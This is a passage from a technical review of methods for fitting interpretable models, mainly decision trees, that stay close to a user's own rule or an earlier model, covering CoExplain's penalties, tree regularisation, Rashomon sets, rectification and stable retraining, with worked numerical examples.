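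Suppose that the behaviour term applies to the network's own predictions. The weight λb then has a simple meaning. Adding the term is like copying every patient's record λb times and labelling the copies with the user's answer instead of the true one. Take a group of patients whom the model can't tell apart. The doctor's tree calls all of them "low", but a share r of them turn out to be "high". If these are the only two outcomes, the loss is smallest when the network gives "high" a probability of

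r / (1 + λb)

The network predicts against the doctor's rule only when r, the share of patients in the group whose cases contradict it, is greater than (1 + λb)/2. When λb is 0, a bare majority is enough. When λb is 0.5, more than three quarters of the cases must contradict the rule. When λb is 1 or above, the network always follows the rule for this group, however many patients there are. The penalty therefore sets the share of contrary cases required, and that share is the same whether the doctor's rule is well founded or a guess.

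Users set the weights through two sliders. Prediction Similarity controls how closely the revised tree should match the current tree's predictions, and Structure Similarity controls how closely it should match the current tree's arrangement. Chen and colleagues say that the sliders together determine λb and λt, but give no formula for converting slider settings into weights. A setting also doesn't guarantee a particular level of similarity, because it could leave one tree almost untouched and transform another, depending on how well each tree already fits the data.

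The two penalties are also on different scales. Cross-entropy is usually below 1 per case, while a squared error in an edit distance can easily reach 9 or 16. Ross advised setting the weight so that the two parts of the loss have similar orders of magnitude. A designer would need to scale these penalties in a similar way for the sliders to have comparable effects.

On the income task, one participant alternated between editing a tree by hand and having CoExplain enhance it. The participant's first tree had an accuracy of 66.02% on the training data. CoExplain proposed four edits that raised accuracy to 71.77%, and the participant accepted them, then made further changes that lowered it to 68.64%. A second round of enhancement raised it to 71.89%. After more editing by the participant, a third round reached 73.77%, and the participant kept that result. Because each round compares the revision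 only with the current tree, a series of small revisions can end far from the rule the user first wrote, even with both sliders set high.

### Why edit distance needs a learned stand-in

Edit distance is a whole number calculated from a finished tree. If gradient descent slightly changes one weight in the network, CART will nearly always produce the same tree, so the distance doesn't change and its slope is zero. Occasionally the change makes CART choose a different test, and the distance jumps by one or more. Either way, the result doesn't show how to change the weights to bring the tree closer to the user's.

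The solution is to train a second model, which Chen and colleagues call a proxy model, that takes the network's weights as input and estimates the distance. Unlike the real distance, the estimate changes smoothly as the weights change, so gradient descent can reduce it.

The idea goes back to tree regularisation, which Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, developed to make neural networks easier to follow. They measured how complicated a network is by fitting a decision tree to its predictions and counting how many tests an average case goes through. This average path length has no gradient either, so they trained a small network, called a surrogate, to estimate it. Their method has two separate steps:

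- Adjust the surrogate to minimise (true path length − estimated path length)².
- Adjust the main network to minimise prediction error + λ × estimated path length.

The squared error makes the surrogate accurate, and its estimate of path length is the penalty on the main network. A network with a shorter estimated path therefore gets a lower loss.

A surrogate can be inaccurate for weights unlike those it was trained on, and gradient descent may then find weights for which it wrongly predicts a short path. To reduce this risk, Wu and colleagues trained the surrogate on random weights as well as weights from earlier in the main network's training, and discarded old examples as training continued. On a speech task, they refitted the surrogate every 25 passes through the data, which raised the average time per pass only slightly, from 2,116 seconds with a standard penalty to 2,191.

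In 2017, Wu and colleagues tested tree regularisation on records of 11,786 intensive care patients with sepsis. Among networks whose trees had average paths of 2 to 10 tests, it gave an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than standard penalties did. Across all their tasks, the trees agreed with the networks on 81% to 93% of test cases. CoExplain's fidelity in 2026 was higher, but its tasks had only four or five attributes.

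A short tree can still conflict with a user's mental model. A sepsis specialist who examined the trees thought it sensible that the mechanical ventilation tree used measurements of breathing. But the tree for deaths in hospital gave high risks to some young patients without organ failure and low risks to some who had it. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) later allowed separate trees for regions that people define in advance, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, arguing that doctors don't expect a single rule to fit every kind of patient. Their method still penalized complexity, measured by path length. CoExplain replaced path length in the penalty with distance from a user's tree.

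Some penalties on a model's reasoning don't need a surrogate. In Ross's method, a person marks an attribute as irrelevant for certain cases, and the penalty measures how much the prediction would change if that attribute changed slightly. A computer can calculate this directly for a neural network. But this kind of penalty controls only which attributes influence the prediction, so it can't make a model follow the doctor's order of tests or use her threshold of 140.

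### What the printed penalties reward

The topology term in CoExplain's paper differs from tree regularisation in an important way. Chen and colleagues print it as the squared error between the estimated and actual edit distances:

topology = (estimated distance − actual distance)²

This penalty on the network itself uses the formula for training a surrogate. It is low when the estimate is accurate, whether the distance is large or small. If the revised tree is ten edits from the user's and the estimate is ten, the penalty is zero. If the tree is two edits away and the estimate is four, the penalty is four.

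The term could even push the tree away from the user's. Suppose the actual distance is six and the estimate is four. CART produces the actual distance outside the network, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. It can lower the penalty only by raising the estimate toward six, which moves the network's weights toward values that the proxy associates with a more distant tree. An estimate that is too high has the opposite effect. Turning up the Structure Similarity slider would strengthen both effects. The term would also make the extra weight on a locked rule ineffective, since that weight works only by increasing the distance.

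Replacing the squared error with the estimated distance would fix the problem, provided that a separate step trains the proxy, as in tree regularisation. The surrounding text shows that Chen and colleagues intended to penalise dissimilar trees, so the printed formula may just be a careless summary of software that works correctly. Readers can't check this because the paper names no code release, whereas Wu and colleagues released a toolbox for tree regularisation. Chen and colleagues have posted only one version of the preprint, dated 13 February 2026.

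In the paper's formula, the behaviour term compares the predictions of the user's tree with those of the distilled tree. The distilled tree comes from CART, so neither its predictions nor its structure has a gradient. If the software follows the formula, the term adds to the loss but doesn't influence training, and the Prediction Similarity slider does nothing. The obvious remedy is to compare the user's tree with the network's own predictions, which do have a gradient. The distilled tree's predictions would then match the network's in most cases.

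CoExplain could still produce trees that resemble the user's if both penalties failed. Training starts from the user's tree, and a short run may not move the network far. Threshold enhancement freezes nearly everything, and users can reject edits they dislike. The software also checks the topology of the distilled tree at each batch, and might use this check to discard trees that have changed too much. In the study, trees edited with CoExplain were closer to the guideline rules than trees learned from data alone, but these other features could explain that result without the penalties.

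One could test the penalties directly by starting from the same user's tree, training once with λb and λt at zero and again with each set high, and measuring how far each result is from the original. Chen and colleagues report no such comparison. They applied the method to 21,837 heart recordings, using rules from an electrocardiogram textbook as the reference model. It reached 92.02% accuracy over 21 possible diagnoses, with an AUC of 0.836. We can't tell how much the penalties contributed to these results because there is no version trained without them for comparison. The accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because most patients have few of the 21 diagnoses, so a model that always answered "no" might score well.

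### Applying the user's preference after the fit

CoExplain trains for accuracy and similarity at the same time. Afrabandpey, Peltola and colleagues (2020) argued for separating them in *A decision-theoretic approach for model interpretability in Bayesian framework*. In Bayesian statistics, a prior expresses what an analyst believes about the world before seeing the data. Researchers had often used priors that favour simple models to make their models readable. Afrabandpey and colleagues objected that the wish for a readable model is a fact about the user, not about how the data arose. Building that wish into the prior can distort what the model learns, and it doesn't guarantee a good trade-off between accuracy and readability.

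Their method first fits the most accurate model it can, however complicated. It then looks for the tree with the highest utility:

utility = closeness to the accurate model's predictions − α × number of leaves

Afrabandpey and colleagues illustrated the benefit of the two-step approach with noisy measurements of a smooth, rising curve. A tree of depth four fitted directly to the measurements followed the noise. A tree of the same depth fitted to an accurate smooth model of the data came much closer to the true curve, because the smooth model had removed most of the noise. They also compared the two approaches at each tree size on seven real datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, averaging over 50 runs. The two-step trees were more accurate in every comparison except the one between three-leaf trees for car insurance risk. For the smallest trees, the differences were too small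 to be credible, since no tree of that size could capture much of the pattern.

A tree that a user has written can contain both knowledge and preferences, so the objection to priors doesn't settle how to treat it. Buntine put the expert's model in the prior because it contained knowledge about the world. A doctor's belief that cholesterol matters is also evidence about heart disease, but her wish to see blood pressure tested first, because she always checks it first, is a preference. The belief should influence what the model learns, especially when data are scarce, while the preference should affect only the choice among models that have already learned it. CoExplain's penalties treat the two alike. A written tree doesn't show which of its parts are beliefs and which are preferences, but a system could ask the user.

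Afrabandpey and colleagues penalised the number of leaves, but the same approach would work with distance from the user's tree. Each edit would then lower a tree's utility by a fixed amount. The method scores finished trees, so it needs no gradient or proxy and can use the exact edit distance, or path distance if the doctor cares more about the size of threshold changes. The accurate model can still serve as a benchmark, showing her how much accuracy she loses by preferring a tree closer to her own.

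The drawback is that the best compromise can be hard to find, because the number of possible trees grows extremely quickly with depth and algorithms that build a tree one test at a time can miss it. But an exhaustive search is sometimes feasible for trees small enough for people to read. A program could search a list of near-best trees, like those McTavish and colleagues compiled, for the one closest to the user's own.

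## What theory says about the cost in accuracy

How much accuracy a user must give up to stay close to her own tree depends partly on simple arithmetic. Two models can differ in accuracy by no more than the share of cases on which they disagree, because every other case adds the same amount to both. If a reference model has accuracy a, and a revision agrees with it on a share s of the same cases, then

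a − (1 − s) ≤ accuracy of the revision ≤ a + (1 − s)

### What this means for the reference model and the slider

The choice of reference model matters, as figures from Chen and colleagues illustrate. One participant's first income tree was 66% accurate, while models fitted to data alone averaged 79% over the three tasks. These figures come from different cases, but if they came from the same ones, a revision that agreed with the user's tree on 95% of cases would be at most 71% accurate, while one that agreed with the fitted model on 95% would be at least 74% accurate.

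| Prediction similarity to the reference | Possible accuracy if the reference is the user's tree (66%) | Possible accuracy if the reference is the fitted model (79%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66% | 79% |
| 95% | 61% to 71% | 74% to 84% |
| 90% | 56% to 76% | 69% to 89% |
| 80% | 46% to 86% | 59% to 99% |

A revision that makes nearly the same predictions as the original tree can therefore be only slightly more or less accurate than that tree. A user whose tree is 66% accurate and who wants 75% must accept new predictions for at least 9% of cases, whatever algorithm she uses.

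The participant's edit history illustrates this limit. The final tree was right about 1,181 people, or 73.77%, which implies a training set of 1,601. CoExplain's first four edits raised the number of correct predictions from 1,057 to 1,149, so they changed the predictions for at least 92 people, or 5.7%. A strict requirement of 95% similarity would have ruled out this improvement, even though the edits were small. The final tree's predictions differed from those of the participant's first tree for at least 124 people.

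CoExplain's Prediction Similarity slider sets the weight of a penalty. If it set the similarity itself, the interface could show the possible range of accuracy next to each setting. That range would apply to only one round of revision, because three rounds at 95% similarity could change 15% of predictions. Accuracy and similarity would also have to be measured on the same cases. CoExplain's interface shows accuracy on the training data, but its slider refers to agreement on the test data, so a user can't combine the two.

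The limit is also useful before anyone knows the outcomes. If a hospital's old and revised trees agree on 97% of this month's patients, the revised tree can be at most three percentage points less accurate on those patients, whatever their outcomes.

Actual gains will usually be smaller than the limit. When there are only two possible outcomes, each changed prediction either corrects an error or creates one. If a revision changes 5% of predictions and three quarters of the changes are corrections, accuracy rises by 2.5 points. Suppose the user's tree and the fitted model disagree on 30% of cases. Given their accuracies, only the fitted model must be right on 21.5% of all cases, and only the user's tree on 8.5%. Adopting the fitted model's answer on a random sixth of the disagreements would change 5% of predictions and raise accuracy by only about 2.2 points. No revision could have an agreement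 rate above 85% with each of the two models, because it must differ from at least one of them wherever they disagree.

Two models can be about equally accurate and still disagree on many cases, although models that rarely disagree must be about equally accurate. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two models that are 90% and 91% accurate. They may disagree on as few as 1% of cases, if the better model only corrects errors made by the other, or as many as 19%, if they never err on the same case. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that, in general, two models can disagree on at most the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each 98% accurate must therefore agree on at least 96% of cases, which leaves little to revise except their form. Two models that are each 79% accurate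 may disagree on up to 42% of cases, so on a difficult task there may be room for a model that reasons quite differently and is just as accurate.

### When an accurate tree lies near the user's

This arithmetic doesn't cover changes to a tree's structure. How much those changes reduce accuracy depends on which accurate trees exist. Reordering the tests in a tree to suit a doctor may not reduce accuracy at all, while leaving out an attribute she dislikes may lower it a great deal.

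The Rashomon set is the collection of all models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the best. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, define the set for decision trees by giving each tree a score:

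score = share of cases wrong + λ × number of leaves

Here λ is the penalty for each leaf, which favours small trees. The set contains every tree, up to a chosen depth, whose score is at most (1 + ε) times the best score.

Suppose the best tree for the doctor's patients has four leaves and gets 20% of them wrong, while her own four-leaf tree gets 22% wrong. With λ at 0.01, the scores are 0.24 and 0.26. A margin of 5% sets the limit at 0.252, which excludes her tree. A margin of 10% raises it to 0.264, so she could keep her tree as it is.

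Now suppose she would accept any tree within two edits of her own. Satisfying her then means accepting the gap in score between the best of those trees and the best tree overall. By definition, this gap is within the margin exactly when the Rashomon set contains a tree within two edits of hers. Repeating the calculation for each number of edits gives the Pareto frontier, the set of trees that cannot be made more accurate without moving further from hers. If the best tree is four edits away, the frontier runs from her own tree, with 22% errors, to the best tree, with 20%. Whether one or two edits would gain most of that difference depends on the data. A program can also search directly for the tree closest to hers that meets a minimum accuracy, an approach researchers have used for retraining.

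### The case that good models are plentiful

Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that noisy data produce large Rashomon sets. Data are noisy when people with identical records can have different outcomes. Noise makes a model's errors vary more from sample to sample, so complex models do worse on new cases. Analysts respond by restricting themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. Simple models can also approximate complex ones, so if a good complex model is surrounded by many others that are nearly as good, some of them are likely to be simple.

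Rudin saw this in work that began in 2007 on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York's power grid. The data were dispatchers' notes and electrical records, some from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and the simpler models let engineers find problems in the data. The argument is weaker for tasks with little noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph. Predicting heart disease from four attributes is more like the manhole task, because patients with the same four readings often have different outcomes.

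Arslan and colleagues note that a Rashomon set may contain more than a trillion trees, even with only ten yes-or-no attributes and trees up to four tests deep. Finding even the single best tree can be very slow on large datasets, and listing every good one takes longer still.

The program SORTeD finds the best tree first and then lists the others in order of score. For each possible first test, it keeps a sorted list of subtrees for the left branch and another for the right. Joining the best subtree from each list gives the best tree that starts with that test. To get the next best tree, the program replaces either the left or the right subtree with the next one in its list. If the two best left subtrees score 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best right subtrees score 0.10 and 0.32, the best total is 0.20 and the next is 0.42. Users can stop the program at any point and still have the best trees.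 They can also filter the list by size, or by attributes that a tree must or must not use. SORTeD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS, an earlier program.

*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer program, PRAXIS, that is faster but can miss some trees. It uses a fast method to build one reasonably good tree under each possible test, and drops the test if that tree's score is over the limit, even though a better tree under the same test might have met it. On 22 datasets for which the complete set of trees was available, PRAXIS found at least 98% of them on average. The table gives its run times for trees up to five tests deep.

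| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no attributes | PRAXIS | SORTeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (arrests) | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.8 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Adult (income) | 48,842 | 209 | 4.5 minutes | 16 hours |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 minutes | Not finished within 90 hours or 200 GB of memory |

CoExplain's income task uses five attributes from the Adult data and trees up to four tests deep, so it should be practical, at least with PRAXIS, to search the near-best trees for the one closest to a participant's own.

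Poorly chosen settings can exclude a user's tree before the search begins. These programs work only with yes-or-no attributes, so someone must first turn blood pressure into tests such as "137 or above". If the doctor's threshold is 140 but "140 or above" is not among the tests, no tree on the list will use it. Adding her tests to the data solves this.

The penalty for leaves can also exclude familiar trees. Heile and colleagues measured these run times with λ at 0.02 and a margin of 3%. With those settings, a four-leaf tree that misclassifies 20% of patients scores 0.28. If that is the best score, the limit is 0.288. A tree that makes the same predictions with one extra leaf scores 0.30, so a redundant test that the doctor likes to see would exclude it.

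### Why a large set may contain nothing familiar

Even a Rashomon set of a trillion trees may contain none that resembles a particular user's mental model. Heile and colleagues cite an estimate that even large Rashomon sets make up only about 10⁻³⁷ per cent of all possible models. Rudin's argument supports the idea that the set contains a simple model, but many simple models are very different from the user's.

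The limit on accuracy also implies a minimum distance from the user's model. If the user's tree is 66% accurate and the best model is 79% accurate, every model within one percentage point of the best must differ from the user's tree on at least 12% of cases, however many such models there are.

Structure can be just as restrictive. If age predicts heart disease so well that every near-best tree tests it, a user who considers age irrelevant will find no near-best tree she likes. If another attribute carries almost the same information, as with the two laboratories' cholesterol readings, replacing age may reduce accuracy very little. If a complete list of near-best trees contains none that omits age, leaving age out must reduce accuracy by more than the margin. If PRAXIS finds no such tree, that is strong evidence but not proof, since the program can miss a few trees.

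Some constraints on a tree's form seem to reduce accuracy only a little. In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) require that along any path, the groups that leave the tree earlier have higher risk than those that leave later, so that a clinician reaches the most urgent cases after few tests. They list the near-best trees that meet this condition. In their tests on clinical and public data, these trees matched or outperformed falling rule lists and other interpretable models. But trees with very different attributes and thresholds can meet such a condition. Matching a user's own tree is a much more specific constraint, and that tree may even violate the condition. For example, if the doctor stops at once when blood pressure is normal, her low-risk patients leave first.

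A list of near-best trees can also show where following the user is likely to reduce accuracy. If nearly all of them predict low risk for a group of patients and the doctor predicts high risk, adopting her prediction will probably make the model less accurate. If the trees disagree about the group, the model can adopt her prediction with little loss of accuracy. Predictions for such patients may later change, however. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the cases on which near-best models disagree often include most of those whose predictions change when a model is updated.

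### Rectification

Penalties and searches bring a model closer to the user's rule. Rectification makes the model follow the rule exactly. Coste-Marquis and Marquis (2023), in *Rectifying Binary Classifiers*, study it for models with two possible outcomes. Wherever the user's rule applies, the rectified model gives the rule's answer, and everywhere else it keeps its old prediction. If two of the user's rules conflict on a case, the old prediction stays. For a model that either flags a patient or doesn't, the new model flags a patient if

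(the old model flags the patient AND no rule forbids it) OR a rule requires it

where a rule counts only if no other rule contradicts it for that patient.

Coste-Marquis and Marquis set out six conditions that a correction should meet, including that predictions already consistent with the rule stay the same and that rewording the rule makes no difference. They prove that with two possible outcomes, only one set of predictions satisfies all six. If the model and the rule are both decision trees, a program can build the corrected model in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Retraining doesn't guarantee that a correction takes effect. For example, a hospital can add a corrected case to its data and fit a new tree that still gets the case wrong.

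Suppose the fitted tree flags only patients who are 60 or over and have a maximum heart rate below 130. It has two tests and three leaves, two of which are "don't flag". The doctor's rule is to flag anyone whose blood pressure and cholesterol are both raised. Rectification replaces each "don't flag" leaf with her two tests. The tree now flags a 50-year-old with a blood pressure of 150 and cholesterol of 260. It still flags a 70-year-old with a maximum heart rate of 120 and normal blood pressure and cholesterol, because her rule doesn't cover him.

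The tree has grown from 5 nodes to 13. A designer could get the same predictions from another 13-node tree that puts the doctor's two tests at the top and uses the fitted tree for everyone they don't flag. The proof shows uniqueness only for the predictions, so the designer can choose the tree that begins with the doctor's reasoning.

Rectification is useful only when the rule doesn't cover every case. If the doctor supplies a tree that gives an answer for every patient, the result is her tree, with the same accuracy her tree had before.

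Keeping every prediction that the user's rules don't cover can also produce a strange model. In an example from Coste-Marquis and Marquis, a bank's model approves loans for people with high incomes who have not repaid a previous loan, and for people with low incomes who have debts. An employee adds two rules: approve people with low incomes and no debts, and refuse anyone who has not repaid a previous loan. The rectified model approves exactly the people with low incomes who have repaid a previous loan. It still refuses a customer with a high income, a repaid loan and no debts, because the original model did and neither rule covers that customer. The employee would presumably object, but to fix the problem she would have to notice it and write a third rule.

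### How rectification affects the size of a tree

A rule with k conditions adds up to 2k nodes at each leaf that it may need to change. In the doctor's case, two conditions and two leaves added eight nodes. *Rectification for Decision Trees*, a guide from CRIL, the French laboratory where Coste-Marquis and Marquis work, shows the same growth in a tree of 1,079 nodes fitted to the COMPAS data. A rule with four conditions expanded it to 3,559 nodes, which corresponds to eight extra nodes at each of 310 leaves. The software then removed impossible branches and tests whose outcomes no longer mattered, which left 619 nodes, still too many for most people to read through. The final tree was smaller than the original because a whole group of people now received the same answer.

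Repeated corrections can make a readable tree unreadable. Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2026), in *A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees*, treat a more accurate but unreadable model as the expert. Whenever a small tree disagrees with that model on a case, they extract a rule from the model and use it to correct the tree. On the Cleveland heart disease data, the median tree grew from 29 nodes to 36 after one correction, 48 after two and 247 after eleven. On a dataset about biodegradable chemicals, 42 corrections took the median tree from 30 nodes to 57,826.

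Audemard and colleagues compared rectification with retraining on extra cases made to fit each rule. On the Cleveland data, the retrained trees stayed at 29 nodes, but their agreement with the more accurate model rose from 86.8% to 89.6% after one correction, fell back to 86.8% after the next and finished at 93.4%. Rectification raised agreement at every step until it reached 100%. However, agreement was measured on the same cases that had triggered the corrections, so the 100% is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison still shows a choice between a tree that stays small and one that is certain to follow every rule.

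### When the user's rule is wrong

Coste-Marquis and Marquis assume that the user's rule is more reliable than the model, and they leave faulty rules to later research. If the rule covers a share c of cases, rectification changes overall accuracy by

c × (accuracy of the rule on those cases − accuracy of the old model on those cases)

Suppose the doctor's rule covers 10% of patients, and the fitted tree classifies 80% of those patients correctly. If her rule classifies 90% of them correctly, overall accuracy rises by one point. If it classifies only 50% correctly, accuracy falls by three points. The hospital can put an upper bound on the loss without knowing any outcomes, by counting the predictions that would change. If rectification changes 4% of all predictions, accuracy can fall by at most four points.

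Chen and colleagues warn that users may write incomplete, biased or mistaken rules and be overconfident in them. If CoExplain's penalties work as intended, enough contrary cases can outweigh a rule when the penalty weight is low. Rectification has no such safeguard because it doesn't use the data.

In CRIL's COMPAS example, correcting one person's prediction changes the predictions for a whole group. The tree, fitted to 4,320 records, had wrongly predicted that this person would not be arrested again. The software finds the conditions that led to this prediction, including having no earlier offences and not being under 25. The example then supposes the user knows that everyone who meets these conditions should get the opposite prediction, and the software rectifies the tree accordingly. This corrects the original error, but the tree now also predicts a new arrest for everyone else who meets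 the conditions, whom it had previously rated as unlikely to be arrested. CRIL doesn't report the tree's accuracy after the change.

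## What retraining experiments show about the cost of a stable structure

Arithmetic can set limits on how much accuracy a model loses by staying close to a reference model, but only experiments can measure the loss on real data. Most of the measurements come from retraining. For example, a hospital fits a decision tree to its records, doctors get used to it, and a year later the hospital fits a new tree to the old and new patients together. The new tree may look quite different even if the disease hasn't changed. Several research groups have kept retrained models close to their predecessors and measured the loss in accuracy. However, their reference models all came from data, and a doctor's beliefs about heart disease may be much further from an accurate model than last year's tree is.

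### Picking a typical tree

In 2023, Bertsimas and Digalakis applied their path distance to six medical datasets, ranging from 569 breast masses to 35,954 patients with injured spleens. They fitted many trees to random resamples of part of the training data, which represented a hospital's early records, and then many more to resamples of all the training data. For each later tree, they calculated the average distance from the early trees and the AUC on patients kept out of training. The trees with the best trade-offs between distance and AUC formed a Pareto frontier, which held about five trees on average and never more than nine.

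The most accurate tree on the frontier had an average AUC of 0.80, and its distance from the early trees was 4.06% of the maximum. The most stable tree had an average AUC of 0.763 and a distance of 2.51%. Bertsimas and Digalakis describe this as a 4.6% decrease in predictive power for a 38% improvement in stability. But an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the drop of 0.037 is about an eighth of the most accurate tree's advantage over chance.

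A hospital could choose a tree between these two extremes and lose less accuracy. The study may also overstate the loss, because its method allows the AUC used for choosing a tree to come from "validation or testing" data. If the researchers chose the most accurate of many trees by its results on the test patients, luck probably raised its score on those patients. The most stable tree's score did not benefit in this way, because its selection depended on distance. On three of the six datasets, it still had a higher average AUC than a tree tuned in the usual way, by cross-validation.

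The method chooses the tree closest to many early trees taken together, so it doesn't keep the new tree close to any particular old one. A doctor who has worked with one tree for a year would care about the distance from that tree. The trees were also large, averaging 43.5 nodes for the stable ones and 55.9 for the accurate ones, compared with seven in the doctor's tree for heart risk.

### Setting an accuracy limit first

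In *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences* (2024, revised February 2025), Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues fix the acceptable loss of accuracy in advance and then look for the least change. A model qualifies for a given period if its error is at most (1 + α) times the lowest error for that period. The method picks one qualifying model per period to minimize the total distance between consecutive models.

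Suppose a hospital has two candidate trees for each of two years. In the first year, tree A gets 20% of patients wrong and tree B gets 20.5% wrong. In the second year, tree C gets 19% wrong and tree D gets 19.5% wrong. Ordinary retraining would choose A and then C. If the distance is 6% from A to C but only 1% from B to D, the hospital might prefer B and then D, giving up half a percentage point of accuracy each year to avoid most of the change. With α at 0.05, the error limits are 21% and 19.95%, so all four trees qualify and the method can choose B and D.

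A program can discard the candidate models that miss the accuracy limit, then choose one model per period so that the total distance between consecutive models is as small as possible. This is a shortest-path problem, which a program can solve quickly even with hundreds of candidates and many periods. It can choose only among models that someone has already fitted. In a simulation with linear models and small values of α, this restriction made the results 1% to 3% worse in both accuracy and stability than those from a search over all possible models.

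Bertsimas and colleagues tested the method on records of 168,815 patients from a Connecticut hospital system, to predict death or discharge to hospice care. They also used 37,921 school yearbook photos and about 200,000 news headlines. They tried four kinds of model on each dataset and report that a 2% reduction in predictive power brought a 30% improvement in stability on average.

The average loss of 1.93% when α was 0.1 is higher than the typical loss because a single neural network, which lost 15% on the hospital data, accounts for most of it. The other eleven combinations of model and dataset lost 0.74% on average. With α at 0.05, the average loss over all twelve was 0.64%, and stability still improved by 30%.

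The table gives the results for decision trees.

| Allowed increase in error (α) | Less structural change, hospital data | Loss of AUC, hospital data | Less structural change, all three datasets | Loss of accuracy, all three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.9% | none | 20.6% | 0.56% |
| 2% | 25.0% | 0.31% | 25.9% | 1.08% |
| 5% or 10% | 29.7% | 0.20% | 29.1% | 1.58% |

The hospital results are more relevant here because nobody could have read the trees for the photos and headlines as reasons. Those trees tested the hundreds of numbers or more that a neural network had produced from each item. On the hospital data, most of the improvement came with the smallest tolerance, and the loss never exceeded 0.31%, which would be less than 0.003 for a tree with an AUC of 0.85.

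The hospital that put the method into production used XGBoost rather than a readable tree. Stability improved there by 23% to 25% with practically no change in AUC. In a simulation of ten successive updates, the method kept the new model closer to its predecessor than ordinary retraining did in eight updates, equally close in one and less close in one. Bertsimas and colleagues argue that stable models keep the trust of expert users, but their experiments did not measure doctors' trust.

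### Anchoring an additive model

In November 2026, Côté and Côté tried a simpler technique on explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which are GAMs that build each curve out of many small trees and add terms for some pairs of attributes. In this technique, which actuaries call sequential modelling, the new model starts from the old model's predictions and learns only the corrections needed to fit the new data. Côté and Côté used three car insurance datasets with 100,021 to 183,999 policyholders and predicted the number of claims, the average cost of a claim and the total cost for each.

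The experiments measured structural change by the square root of the MSS, the average squared shift in a model's curves. Anchoring cut this figure by about half or more in eight of the nine cases, and in the ninth it rose slightly. Predictions also changed less. On the dataset of 163,212 policyholders, an ordinary refit changed the predicted number of claims by 6.1% on average, compared with 2.4% for an anchored refit.

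The measure of accuracy was deviance, which is lower when predictions are closer to the outcomes. For claim counts, a policyholder with y claims and a predicted number p contributes

2 × [ y ln(y/p) − y + p ]

and the deviance is the average over all policyholders. The logarithmic term is zero for anyone without a claim. If the model predicts 0.1 claims, a driver who has none adds 0.2 and a driver who has one adds about 2.8. Anchoring raised the deviance in all nine cases, by less than 1% in eight of them and by 2.2% in the other.

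An increase of 1% in deviance is not negligible, because most of the deviance comes from luck, and no model can predict which careful driver will have an accident. When Côté and Côté compared four kinds of model on the 163,212 policyholders, the worst had a deviance for claim counts only 0.8% above the best. A fairer test is whether an anchored EBM still predicts better than a simpler model, so the table compares it with a generalised linear model (GLM), in which the effect of each numerical attribute is a straight line.

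| Prediction | Deviance: GLM | Deviance: EBM, ordinary refit | Deviance: EBM, anchored | Structural change: GLM | Structural change: EBM, ordinary refit | Structural change: EBM, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 0.5371 | 0.5346 | 0.5352 | 0.021 | 0.108 | 0.052 |
| Average cost of a claim | 2.053 | 2.047 | 2.063 | 0.065 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Total cost | 75.29 | 75.26 | 76.88 | 0.062 | 0.170 | 0.069 |

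For the number of claims, anchoring reduced the EBM's advantage over the GLM by about a quarter. For the other two predictions, the anchored EBM was less accurate than the GLM, and for total cost it was also less stable. An insurer who cares a great deal about stability might do better to choose a simpler kind of model than to restrain a flexible one.

Anchoring had almost no effect on the GLM. The technique does not penalise change, so the GLM moved from its new starting point to the same coefficients an ordinary refit would have found. An EBM learns in many small steps, and its starting point presumably matters because training stops before the model has changed much. CoExplain starts from the user's tree, which could have a similar effect.

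None of the insurance datasets recorded when each policy was written, so Côté and Côté picked 30% of the policies at random to serve as the new data. The Connecticut hospital's data showed no obvious shift over time either. Staying close to an old model should reduce accuracy more when conditions have changed, because part of what the old model learned is then out of date.

### Penalties on predictions alone

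Some methods hold a new model's predictions near the old ones and leave its structure free. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016), in *Launch and Iterate*, call the share of cases whose prediction changes "churn", which is 1 minus prediction similarity. Their method replaces the true labels, +1 and −1, before the new model learns from them:

- if the old model was right, new label = α × old score + (1 − α) × true label
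- if the old model was wrong, new label = ε × true label

Suppose α and ε are both 0.5 and a patient's true label is +1. If the old model's score was 0.4, which has the correct sign, the new label is 0.7. If the score was −0.4, the new label is 0.5. When the old model was wrong, the method weakens the correct label but never reverses it. CoExplain's behaviour penalty instead pulls the network toward the user's answer on every case, including those the user gets wrong.

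With these settings, Cormier and colleagues cut churn by 14% to 46% in nine tests across three datasets and three kinds of model. Accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.2 percentage points. But in one test that applied the method repeatedly, stronger settings hurt accuracy, which fell sharply once α went above 0.8.

Fewer changes also make an update easier to check, because people can concentrate on the cases where the old and new models disagree. For one model of activity on Twitter, the method reduced churn by 30%. The chance of confirming that the new model was better, using 100 labelled disagreements, rose from 42% to 87%. A doctor could check a revised tree in the same way, by looking up the outcomes of the patients whose predictions changed.

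None of those models was a single tree. Blørstad, Lunde and Blaser (2024), in *Stable Update of Regression Trees*, applied a similar idea to trees that predict a number, such as a house price. They added the squared difference between the old and new predictions to the training objective, with a weight α. Each leaf of the new tree then predicts

(average outcome in the data + α × average old prediction) / (1 + α)

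They also tried a weight that increased with the old tree's certainty about each case, much as Buntine's experts drew the links they were sure of in black.

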